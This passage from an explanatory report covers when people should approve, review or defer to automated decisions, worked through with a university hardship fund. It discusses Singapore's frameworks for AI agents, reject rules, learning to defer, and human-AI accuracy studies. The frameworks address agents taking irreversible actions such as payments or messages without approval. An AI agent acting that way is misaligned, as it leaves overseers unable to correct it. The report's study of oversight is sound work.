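| **Low severity** | Software repays a bus fare from a clear receipt | Software repays bus fares from blurred photographs |

The matrix does not assign an arrangement to each cell. PDPC works through only one simple example, an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer decides whether to buy, so the shop needs no human intervention, however often it makes bad recommendations.

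The choice is hardest in the top left cell. The stakes favour having an officer approve each draft, but an officer who has read two hundred sound drafts in a row is less likely to notice one that is wrong. Before relying on the officer's signature, the organisation should make sure that the officer has something to add, such as information from a conversation with the student.

PDPC mentions other factors in a footnote, including whether people can reverse the harm and whether human involvement is feasible. Feasibility was a major factor for Grab, a ride-hailing company that allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. Grab leaves people out of the loop because they could not review so many allocations in time and because a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. Suade, which makes financial reporting software, uses two arrangements in one product. Experts must approve the product's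 results, because interpreting them takes specialist knowledge and mistakes are expensive. For tuning the model, Suade has people over the loop, because customers disagree about which kind of error they prefer. DBS Bank, according to Computer Weekly, considered the matrix and put people over the loop in its checks for money laundering.

In January 2026, Singapore extended this approach to AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Agents are software systems, many built on language models, that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), moves reversibility from the footnote into the main assessment. For example, an agent can reschedule a meeting but can't take back an email it has sent to an outsider.

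IMDA's new framework also suggests human approval for individual actions that are high-stakes or irreversible, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and messages, so under a strict reading a human would have to approve every grant in version B. IMDA also describes a looser arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and that would suit a hardship fund better.

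The May 2026 version also adds a recommendation to track how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few changes and very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. IMDA's other addition is a suggestion that systems refuse to act when supervisors are unreachable. A system that normally acts unless the officer stops it would then have to wait whenever the officer fell ill. The fund would be better protected from uncorrected mistakes, but students would again face delays.

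One of IMDA's cases describes a nearly complete procedure for choosing between the arrangements. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and how feasible human review was. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution for the user to confirm, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes.

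Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers every action there reversible. The company can withdraw access that the agent should not have given, but by then someone may have already read a confidential file. An organisation that copies this method should therefore score how reversible the harm is, as well as the action.

### Whether a person should decide anyway

Some arguments for a human decider do not depend on accuracy. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues on grounds of dignity that decisions about credit, health care, jobs, criminal justice and essential services should not be left entirely to automated systems, and that people should keep the final say or a power of review. A final say requires a gate, but a switch can provide review, so an organisation that accepts this argument still has to choose between them.

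An argument from legitimacy concerns whether a decision is made with proper authority and accountability to the people it affects. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes software that classifies every benefit claim correctly while claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule behind it, a problem that more accurate software would not solve. If the hardship fund refuses everyone who has gambled, a student who is refused needs someone to hear the case that the rule is unfair, even though the software applied it correctly.

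Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. Algorithms also give more weight to what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a student's account of a family breakdown becomes a few points on a scale. But Solove and Matsumi observe that people often review algorithmic output badly, so an officer who reviews the score may not take into account what it left out.

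Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, it went back to having people decide where to look, and they found far fewer. Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies such a right in general, and that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually address the underlying concerns better. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese presents this as a claim to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. However, Huq's conclusion concerns a general right, so an organisation may still have good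 reasons to reserve a particular decision for a person.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, finds a weakness on both sides. People who know all the facts may still not know what they ought to do, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. Suppose an officer is 60% confident that the fund should not cover a debt a student took on to help a brother, and 40% confident that it should. Suppose also that a wrong refusal would be five times as bad as a wrong payment. The expected wrong is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 for refusing and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for paying, so the officer should pay, even though they think the fund probably should not cover the debt.

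The award letter will probably give reasons in favour of paying, and leave out that the officer found them less convincing than the reasons against. Cox concludes that requiring an explanation to match the real reasoning does not favour human deciders, because even a conscientious person often cannot meet that requirement. But we can expect a machine to make "better" decisions only if somebody knows what better means. If the designers build the view they find most likely into the software, it will refuse every student with such a debt, however serious a wrong refusal would be. They could build in the weights instead, but only for the doubts they had already thought of.

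The most practical objection to a human decider is that this person may be blamed for mistakes they had little chance of preventing. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) found that blame for accidents with automated systems fell on operators who had limited knowledge, capacity or control. Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who signs 200 software drafts a day can end up in the same position. The university can name the officer as the person who took each decision, even though the officer had under two minutes for each file and no realistic chance of finding the mistakes.

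The arguments from dignity and legitimacy therefore support having a person make the decision only if that person has real control. They are strongest where the decision depends on a question of fairness that the organisation has not settled, or where the applicant ought to have a hearing before losing something important. For most other decisions, having a person who can reconsider the result and question the rule addresses the same concerns, takes less time and loses less accuracy.

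### The hardship grant, worked through

Suppose the university is in Britain, where it may use version B with the required safeguards, and that it sends every application that mentions health to the officer. Some of the remaining applicants ask for up to £150 for things like books or bus fares. The others owe tuition fees and cannot register for the next year unless the fund pays, so a refusal ends their studies.

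| | Small grant | Grant needed to register |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 1,800 | 60 |
| Effect of a wrong refusal | Some weeks without books or a bus pass | Loss of the student's place |
| Chance to put it right | Usually good | None once registration closes |
| Past cases to learn from | Thousands | Few, with many exceptions |
| What a person could find out | Little beyond the receipts | Whether a sponsor's payment is late, or the department would accept a late start |
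| Officer's time for each | 12 minutes | 2 hours |

Reading every small application would take 360 hours a year, or £9,000 at £25 an hour. If the software awards 1,350 grants and gets 4% of them wrong, the 54 mistakes would cost at most £8,100, and an officer who caught half would save about £4,050. The university would spend more on checking than it saved, and students would wait longer for their money. It should let the software pay these grants, with a weekly spending limit in case of a fault.

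The 450 small refusals need more thought because students bear the consequences. Supervised automation is acceptable if each refusal gives the main reason and lets the student ask the officer for a fresh decision within two working days. The officer should also read a random sample of refusals every month. If the sample shows that students with good claims rarely ask for a fresh decision, the safeguard is not working, and the officer should decide the refusals before they go out, which would take 90 hours a year.

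For the 60 students who may lose their place, task sharing is better in every respect except staff time, and 120 hours a year is manageable. The software can collect the documents, calculate what the student owes and make the payment. It should not score the application, since a model trained on so few cases, and such varied ones, would add little and might sway the officer. Before refusing, the officer should speak to the student and check with the sponsor and the department. The officer also needs a trained deputy, and needs the authority to make an exception to the fund's rules, because otherwise they would be held responsible for refusals they could not prevent.

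Even with the gate, these students lose their places if registration closes while their applications are waiting, although nobody has refused them the grant. The university therefore has to keep registration open for anyone whose application is pending.

It also has to sort the applications correctly. A student who asks for £150 may need exactly that amount to clear a fee debt, and software that sorted by amount alone would treat the case as a small grant. Students should state on the form whether they are able to register, and the software should check their answers against their records. If either source shows a problem, the application goes to the officer, and a false alarm takes only a little of the officer's time.

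## Dividing cases between the algorithm and people

The university in the worked example sorts applications by what is at stake, and the officer decides the ones that could end a student's studies. An organisation can also sort cases by how likely the software is to be wrong. The software then decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person, as Texas does when scoring written exam answers. The main design choice is the threshold, the chance of error above which a case goes to a person.

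### The reject rule

The usual starting point is Chow's reject rule, from pattern recognition research in 1957 and 1970. To "reject" a case means that the software declines to decide it, not that it turns the applicant down. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that the software should decide a case when the expected loss from deciding it is lower than the loss assigned to declining, and decline when it is higher.

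Suppose that a wrong decision costs 100, in pounds or any other unit, that the officer gets 5% of cases wrong, and that a review takes up 3 worth of the officer's time. If the software has a probability *p* of being wrong about a case, the expected costs are:

- software decides: 100 × *p*
- officer decides: 3 + (100 × 0.05) = 8

The software is cheaper when 100 × *p* is less than 8, so it should decide cases in which its chance of error is below 8% and refer those in which it is higher. The threshold is above the officer's own error rate because reviews have a cost. It would be 5% if reviews were free and 25% if each cost 20.

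In a yes-or-no decision, the software pays when a student has more than a 92% chance of qualifying, refuses when the chance is below 8%, and refers the rest to a person. It does not need an exact probability for the clear cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 20% threshold, under which the rule treats cases at 88% and 96% identically. An organisation testing its scores should therefore concentrate on those near the threshold.

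The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose a referral still costs 8, but a wrong refusal costs 100 and a wrong payment costs 20. Refusing a student who has a 10% chance of qualifying has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so that case should go to the officer. Paying a student who has a 70% chance has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the software can pay. The software refuses students whose chance is below 8%, pays those above 60%, and refers the rest to the officer.

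Some organisations will not want to put a number on the harm of a wrong refusal, or cannot measure it in the same unit as staff time. They can set a maximum error rate for the software's own decisions and let it decide as many cases as possible within that limit. Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to the same kind of rule, with a different way of finding the threshold.

### When staff can review only a tenth of cases

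The 8% threshold assumes that the officer has time for every case above it. Suppose that 1,000 applications arrive and the software's chances of error are as follows:

| Software's chance of error | Applications | Average chance of error | Expected errors if software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | 750 | 2% | 15 |
| 8% to 20% | 150 | 12% | 18 |
| Above 20% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The rule would refer 250 applications, but the officer can review only 100. Franc and colleagues show that the best response is to keep the same ranking and move the threshold, here up to 20%, until the referrals fit the available time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces this version, too, to Chow's work in 1957. If many applications score exactly at the threshold, the software can choose at random which of them to refer.

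| Arrangement | Reviews | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 63 | 6,300 |
| Officer reviews the 100 riskiest | 100 | 38 | 4,100 |
| Officer reviews all 250 above 8% | 250 | 27.5 | 3,500 |
| Officer reviews everything | 1,000 | 50 | 8,000 |

Reviewing a tenth of the applications gets most of the benefit. Reviewing all of them costs more than reviewing none, because the officer spends most of the time on cases the software would have decided better. The shortage of staff still adds 600 to the cost, which is the difference between the second and third rows. At the new threshold, leaving a case to the software has an expected cost of 20 and the officer's errors would cost 5, so one more review is worth up to 15 to the university. It should compare that figure with the price of more staff time before accepting the limit of 100.

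A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of referral changes with the reviewers' current load. At the start of term, another referral makes every student behind it wait longer, so the threshold should rise, and it can fall again in a quiet week. The officer's accuracy may also change. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose performance depends on how much they have already done, and sets lower and upper limits on their workload. If the officer's error rate rises from 5% to 9% late in the day, the cost of a referral rises from 8 to 12.

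### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every referral, although people are better at some cases than others. Suppose the software has a 15% chance of error on each of two applications. One involves a family breakdown, where the officer errs 3% of the time, and the other involves irregular self-employed income, where the officer errs 20% of the time. The 8% threshold sends both to the officer. But referral costs 3 + 3 = 6 for the first and 3 + 20 = 23 for the second, compared with 15 for leaving either with the software, so the software should keep the second case.

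Methods that account for this are called learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that if reviews are free and all errors count equally, the best rule is to refer a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the software to be right. If reviews are not free, their cost can be counted against referral, as in the example.

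To train such a system, the organisation needs past cases that record both the right answer and the person's decision. The model has an output for each possible answer and one more for "refer". Training rewards the right answer in every case and also rewards "refer" in cases the person got right, so the model learns to concentrate on the cases people get wrong.

A simpler method trains the software to be as accurate as possible on everything, estimates separately how often the person is right, and compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes effort when the model is too simple, or has too few examples, to learn every kind of case. One of their tests involved sorting small photographs into ten classes, with a simulated reviewer who knew five classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training got 70.1% right and the simpler method 62.3%. In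 another test, a typical person, simulated from labels that real people had given, was right 95.2% of the time alone. Joint training raised this to 96.3%, while the simpler method reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

Referral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested software that flags hateful or offensive tweets and measured how much more often it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the software alone and 3 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45 points, and joint training did not do significantly better. Checking the software and the staff separately would have missed this, so an organisation should check error rates by group for the combined system.

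These experiments used simulated reviewers, and a real organisation may have little data about its staff. It must know what each reviewer decided and whether the decision was right, which for a hardship grant may mean having a panel reconsider old files. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports ways to train good referral rules with far fewer expert decisions. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods learn the rule once from past data. That causes problems when a new officer arrives with different strengths, so the paper proposes learning each officer's strengths as the work comes in. A fund with a single officer may need only a few rules based on known strengths, such as sending all family breakdown cases to the officer.

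### Referring part of a case

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study what they call optimal human dispatching. Their system chooses which parts of each case a person should judge, rather than which cases a person should decide. An AI assesses every part, and a person makes the final decision. A part deserves human attention when it matters to the outcome and the AI's assessment leaves much of the human judgement unexplained. A constant bias is not a reason to refer a part to a person, because the system can correct for it, for example by subtracting a point if the AI always scores clarity one point too high.

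The researchers tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict the average score the reviewers gave on a ten-point scale. With one of the AI models, predictions from the AI's assessments alone missed by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgements of three aspects cut this to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 achieved with human judgements of all ten.

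This does not show an improvement on learning to defer, because none of the eight selection rules that Tan and colleagues compared refers whole cases to people. The best rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have done as well. A language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so they were not new. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved.

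The method is more useful alongside referral. In a hardship application, the software could add up the bank statement while the officer judges only whether the aunt's transfer was income and whether the explanation is credible. But a statistical rule can miss matters that seldom come up. The method never chose ethics, which fewer than 4% of the conference reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues recommend naming such matters in advance and always having a person judge them.

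### A fact-checking experiment

Learning to defer usually assumes that the software doesn't change how people decide a case. But reviewers may put in less effort when they see a confident estimate, or may give it too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) directly measures how reviewers respond to the estimates and uses the results to design the division of cases.

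Their method needs a calibrated estimate *x* from the AI. In their experiment, *x* is the estimated probability that a statement is true. They define *V*(*x*) as the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing *x*. If the AI decided, it would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At *x* = 0.9, for example, the AI would be right 90% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right only 80% of the time, the AI should decide.

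One further assumption makes it possible to predict the results of untested arrangements, namely that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on the message's wording or on which cases the organisation has automated. Under this assumption, if the AI reports only that a statement belongs to a group in which 57% are true, people should do as well as they would on a statement with an individual estimate of 57%.

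The first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, had 1,501 participants from an online panel of US adults. Each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia and could see an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance at another $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had followed the AI on every statement.

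Although these averages were similar, the results differed greatly depending on the AI's estimate. When the AI put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, which is better than guessing. But when its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI alone. People should therefore decide the statements between 0.33 and 0.69, and the AI should decide the rest.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the lost accuracy to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. An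 earlier experiment with professional radiologists found the opposite pattern, so a remedy that works for one group of reviewers may not work for another.

In September 2024, a second group of participants tested five arrangements. Each participant judged eight statements under each arrangement. The predictions below come from the first stage.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
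|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average for the referred cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three signals, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

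Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result, and both arrangements with automation did better than the others, as predicted. However, the gaps in the third and fifth rows are larger than chance alone would usually produce. The gap in the fifth is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people, contrary to the assumption. Even so, the method predicted better than one that treats human accuracy as fixed. Such a method would have predicted 61% for the lowest traffic-light signal, based on the accuracy of people who saw no estimates, but participants reached 73%.

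Letting the AI decide the confident cases also saved work. Averaged over all statements, people spent about 20 seconds on each, compared with about 45 seconds when they decided everything with the AI's estimate.

Showing people the AI's estimate raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when they decided every case, but by only 0.2 points when the AI decided the confident cases, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Confident estimates help people most, and people no longer see those cases when the AI decides them. Across the remaining cases, *V*(*x*) is nearly flat. Learning that the AI's estimate is 45% rather than 60% helps a person little, since neither figure strongly favors one answer. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's estimates would have reached 75.3% accuracy, hardly more than the best arrangement in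 the table.

### The same calculation with a stronger model

Because *V*(*x*) describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could repeat the calculation for a newer AI without running the experiment again. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements with web access. The best arrangement still referred 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its advantage over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of the remaining referrals were close to the edge of the range, where people do only slightly better than the AI.

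The calculation leaves out the cost of reviews. Referring 13.9% of cases would raise overall accuracy by 0.4 points, which is about 3 points on the referred cases. If a review costs 3 and an error 100, as in the earlier example, the reviews would use up nearly the whole benefit. If people decided every case with the new model's estimates on their screens, they would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 points less than the model alone. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

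The range of 0.33 to 0.69 is specific to this task and these participants, who were amateurs checking neutral facts, and it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Another organisation would have to measure its own range. The university could give its officers old applications with known answers, show them the software's estimates, and find out for which estimates the officers outperform the software by enough to justify the time.

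The university should also check the assumption behind the predictions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, stress that it typically fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, human and AI judgements were only weakly correlated, but an officer who reads the same bank statement as the software is likely to share more of its mistakes. The university should therefore test its chosen arrangement, not only predict its results.

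### How referral goes wrong

All of these methods depend on the software's estimate of its own chance of error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule loses its advantage when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of outcome.

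An average error rate can hide poor calibration. Suppose the software gives a group of applications a 5% chance of error and gets exactly 5% wrong. It may still be wrong about 4% of the students with regular wages, who make up nine tenths of the group, and 14% of those with irregular wages. None of the applications from students with irregular wages reach the officer, even though 14% is well above the 8% threshold. The university should compare stated and actual error rates for each large group of applicants, particularly near the threshold.

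Even well-calibrated software makes some confident errors, and it does not refer those cases to a person. If it counts the aunt's transfer as income and puts the student's chance of qualifying at 2%, it refuses the application without referral, and would still do so if the threshold were lowered from 8% to 5%. Someone has to discover the mistake another way and correct how the software treats transfers.

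A model may also give an unusual case a confident score, even when past cases are a poor guide to it. An organisation should therefore refer some cases to a person whatever their score. The hardship fund could send the officer every application with a missing document, an income outside the range of past cases, or a type of expense new to the fund. Reviewing these cases takes time, so the organisation should count them towards the review limit before it sets the threshold for the rest.

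The referred cases are harder than average for people too, and the officer's 5% error rate may come from a period when the officer decided every case. If the officer gets 12% of the referred cases wrong, a referral costs 3 + 12 = 15 instead of 8, and the threshold should be 15%. This could reverse the earlier argument for more staff. The 150 applications between 8% and 20% cost an average of 12 each when the software decides them, so referring them to an officer who gets 12% of them wrong would add 3 to the cost of each. Difficult files may also take longer than the 12 minutes the university planned for.

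A reviewer who sees only difficult cases can lose track of what an ordinary one looks like. The university could mix some ordinary applications into the officer's queue without marking them. This would leave less time for the difficult ones, but it would keep the officer in practice and show how the officer's decisions compare with the software's on ordinary cases.

### The cases that nobody reviews

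When the officer reviews the 100 riskiest of the 1,000 applications, the expected number of errors falls from 63 to 38. If the officer's 5% error rate holds, 5 of those errors are the officer's and the other 33 are among the 900 applications that the software decides alone. Someone still has to supervise the software, and in the EU the university still needs one of Article 22's exceptions to let it refuse students.

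A system of this kind gets human feedback only on the cases it refers, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out, and those cases reveal little about the others. If the university retrains the software on the officer's decisions, the software learns more about cases it already found difficult and nothing about the mistakes it made with confidence. Tan and colleagues recommend full human review of a random sample of cases, which also provides fresh training data.

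Someone must also be responsible for the threshold. If the share of applications referred to the officer drops from 10% to 4% in a month, the applications may have become easier, or the software may have become overconfident after an update. The officer would see only a shorter queue and couldn't tell which had happened. The person responsible needs to see the referral rate and the results of the random reviews, and needs the power to send more cases to the officer or stop the automatic decisions until someone has found the cause.

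## Having a person and an algorithm judge the same case

Referral sends each application either to the software or to the officer. In version A of the hardship fund, both assess every application, and the officer decides after seeing the software's score. Organisations often choose this arrangement because a person decides every case and because they expect the person and the software to correct each other's mistakes.

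An officer may decide better with the score than without it and still do worse than the software alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the university mainly needs to know whether the score helps the officer. If the university could also let the software decide, it needs to know whether the officer and the software together are more accurate than the better of the two alone.

### Average results

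*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an algorithm's output. The paper measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks that were scored differently. People with an algorithm did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better.

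Much depended on which one that was. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the algorithm was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research team, which used the same procedure for both, show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | Algorithm alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

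Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it.

Most of those algorithms are now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 results also included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern has held up with newer technology. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

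People can still improve on a language model's results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The paper attributes this to their skill in drawing out useful answers, checking for errors and judging when to rely on the AI. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current models.

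### Radiologists with an algorithm better than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how good advice can fail to help. The researchers gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from 324 past patients and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured the radiologists' accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

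The AI, a 2019 model that used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but did harm when the AI was uncertain.

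Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view. When the AI's evidence should have led them to multiply their estimate of the odds of disease by 10, they multiplied it by only about 1.8. Underweighting the advice loses some of its benefit but cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

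The harm came from counting shared evidence twice. Suppose the hardship officer starts with even odds, sees the aunt's transfer and concludes that the odds are three to one against the student qualifying. The software also calculates odds of three to one from the same bank statement. If the officer treats these as separate pieces of evidence, the odds become nine to one, or a 90% chance that the student doesn't qualify. But if the software's assessment rests entirely on the same transfer, the odds are still three to one, or 75%.

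The same mistake can lead people to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain disease and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that should raise the radiologist's estimate. But if the radiologist has already noticed a clear shadow, and the AI usually gives X-rays with such shadows 60%, then the 30% should lower it. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, although correct use of the advice would have lowered them.

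Given this behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. They did not study whether training or longer experience would correct the errors, and caution that the result may not apply to generative AI.

The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using a wider set of 15 findings, on which accuracy rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were less accurate to begin with gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. A typical difference between radiologists in either respect was associated with only about half a percentage point of extra gain, and some of Martin's checks did not confirm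 these patterns. Still, an organisation could cheaply test how well its staff's confidence matches their accuracy before giving them an algorithm's scores.

### When advice makes people stop looking

Advice can lower accuracy even if people interpret it perfectly. Suppose a phone call always settles whether a student qualifies, and the officer counts the effort of calling as a loss of 3 and a mistake as a loss of 100. Without a score, the officer thinks the student is as likely to qualify as not, so they make the call and get the decision right. If a calibrated score then puts the student's chance of qualifying at 98%, skipping the call has an expected loss of 2, so the officer skips it. The university may welcome the time saved, but it should know that about 2 in 100 such decisions will now be wrong, whereas none were before.

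Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that if there are only two possible states, such as "qualifies" and "does not qualify", advice cannot make a rational person's decisions worse on average. Their proof assumes that the effort of checking depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so that settling a small remaining doubt takes little effort. A phone call takes the same time however sure the officer is, so the proof does not cover the hardship example.

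With three possible states, advice can do harm even under their assumption. In one example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps mildly ill ones and harms patients who should not receive it. Advice may make a doctor confident enough to stop testing when further tests would have led to better treatment decisions. With four states, advice may also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most.

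Better advice does not necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues show that as harmful advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they improve. The university can limit the problem by requiring certain checks whatever the score. For example, it could require the officer to ask about every large unexplained transfer before refusing an application.

### When a person, the algorithm or the pair does best

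Amin and colleagues define the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus the harm people do by misusing it. In their model, a person knows how reliable each source is but doesn't account for the evidence the sources share. The benefit depends on the algorithm's quality and on the overlap, the share of the algorithm's information that the person already has.

Suppose the officer and the software each estimate how much money a student needs, and that the harm from a mistake grows with the square of the error. The quality of information is its precision, which is higher when estimates vary less around the truth. Let general knowledge about students have a precision of 1, the officer's information a precision of *h* and the software's a precision of *a*, and let *s* be the overlap. The average squared errors are:

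- officer alone: 1 ÷ (1 + *h*)
- software alone: 1 ÷ (1 + *a*)
- officer with the software's estimate: (1 ÷ *T*) + (2 × *s* × *a* ÷ *T*²), where *T* = 1 + *h* + *a*

The last term is the extra error caused by the overlap. If *h* and *a* are both 1 and the officer already has two thirds of the software's information, *T* is 3 and the officer's error with advice is 0.333 + 0.148 = 0.481. In the table, the software improves while the officer and the overlap stay the same. The last column shows what someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would achieve.

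| Software's precision | Officer alone | Software alone | Officer with software | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

Apart from the ideal combination, the officer alone does best when the software is weak, because the software's estimate adds little and the officer counts most of it twice. The two together do best when the software is as good as the officer, and the software alone does best when it is clearly better. In that last case, the software already has 93% of the officer's information, so even an officer who combined the estimates perfectly would barely improve on it.

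The overlap between the officer's information and the software's matters as much as the software's quality. If the officer has less than half of the software's information, its advice always helps the officer, however weak the software is. In this example, the pair is never the best choice once the overlap exceeds 75%. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an algorithm improves, provided that it uses the same kinds of data. Under their assumptions, the algorithm alone eventually becomes the best choice unless people learn to use it better.

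Combining separate evidence can make a diagnosis much more reliable. Suppose 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy patients. If only one source of evidence is available and it points to the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If the doctor and the AI both suspect the disease based on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

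An organisation is unlikely to know its overlap exactly, and real errors will not follow these formulas. But it can reduce the overlap by giving staff information that the software lacks, such as what a student says on the phone. Amin and colleagues suggest training algorithms to predict what people miss, which also reduces the overlap.

### Whether people resist bad advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an algorithm that discriminates. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen for a job did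 well at adding numbers, or if one they had chosen for a loan returned more of the money.

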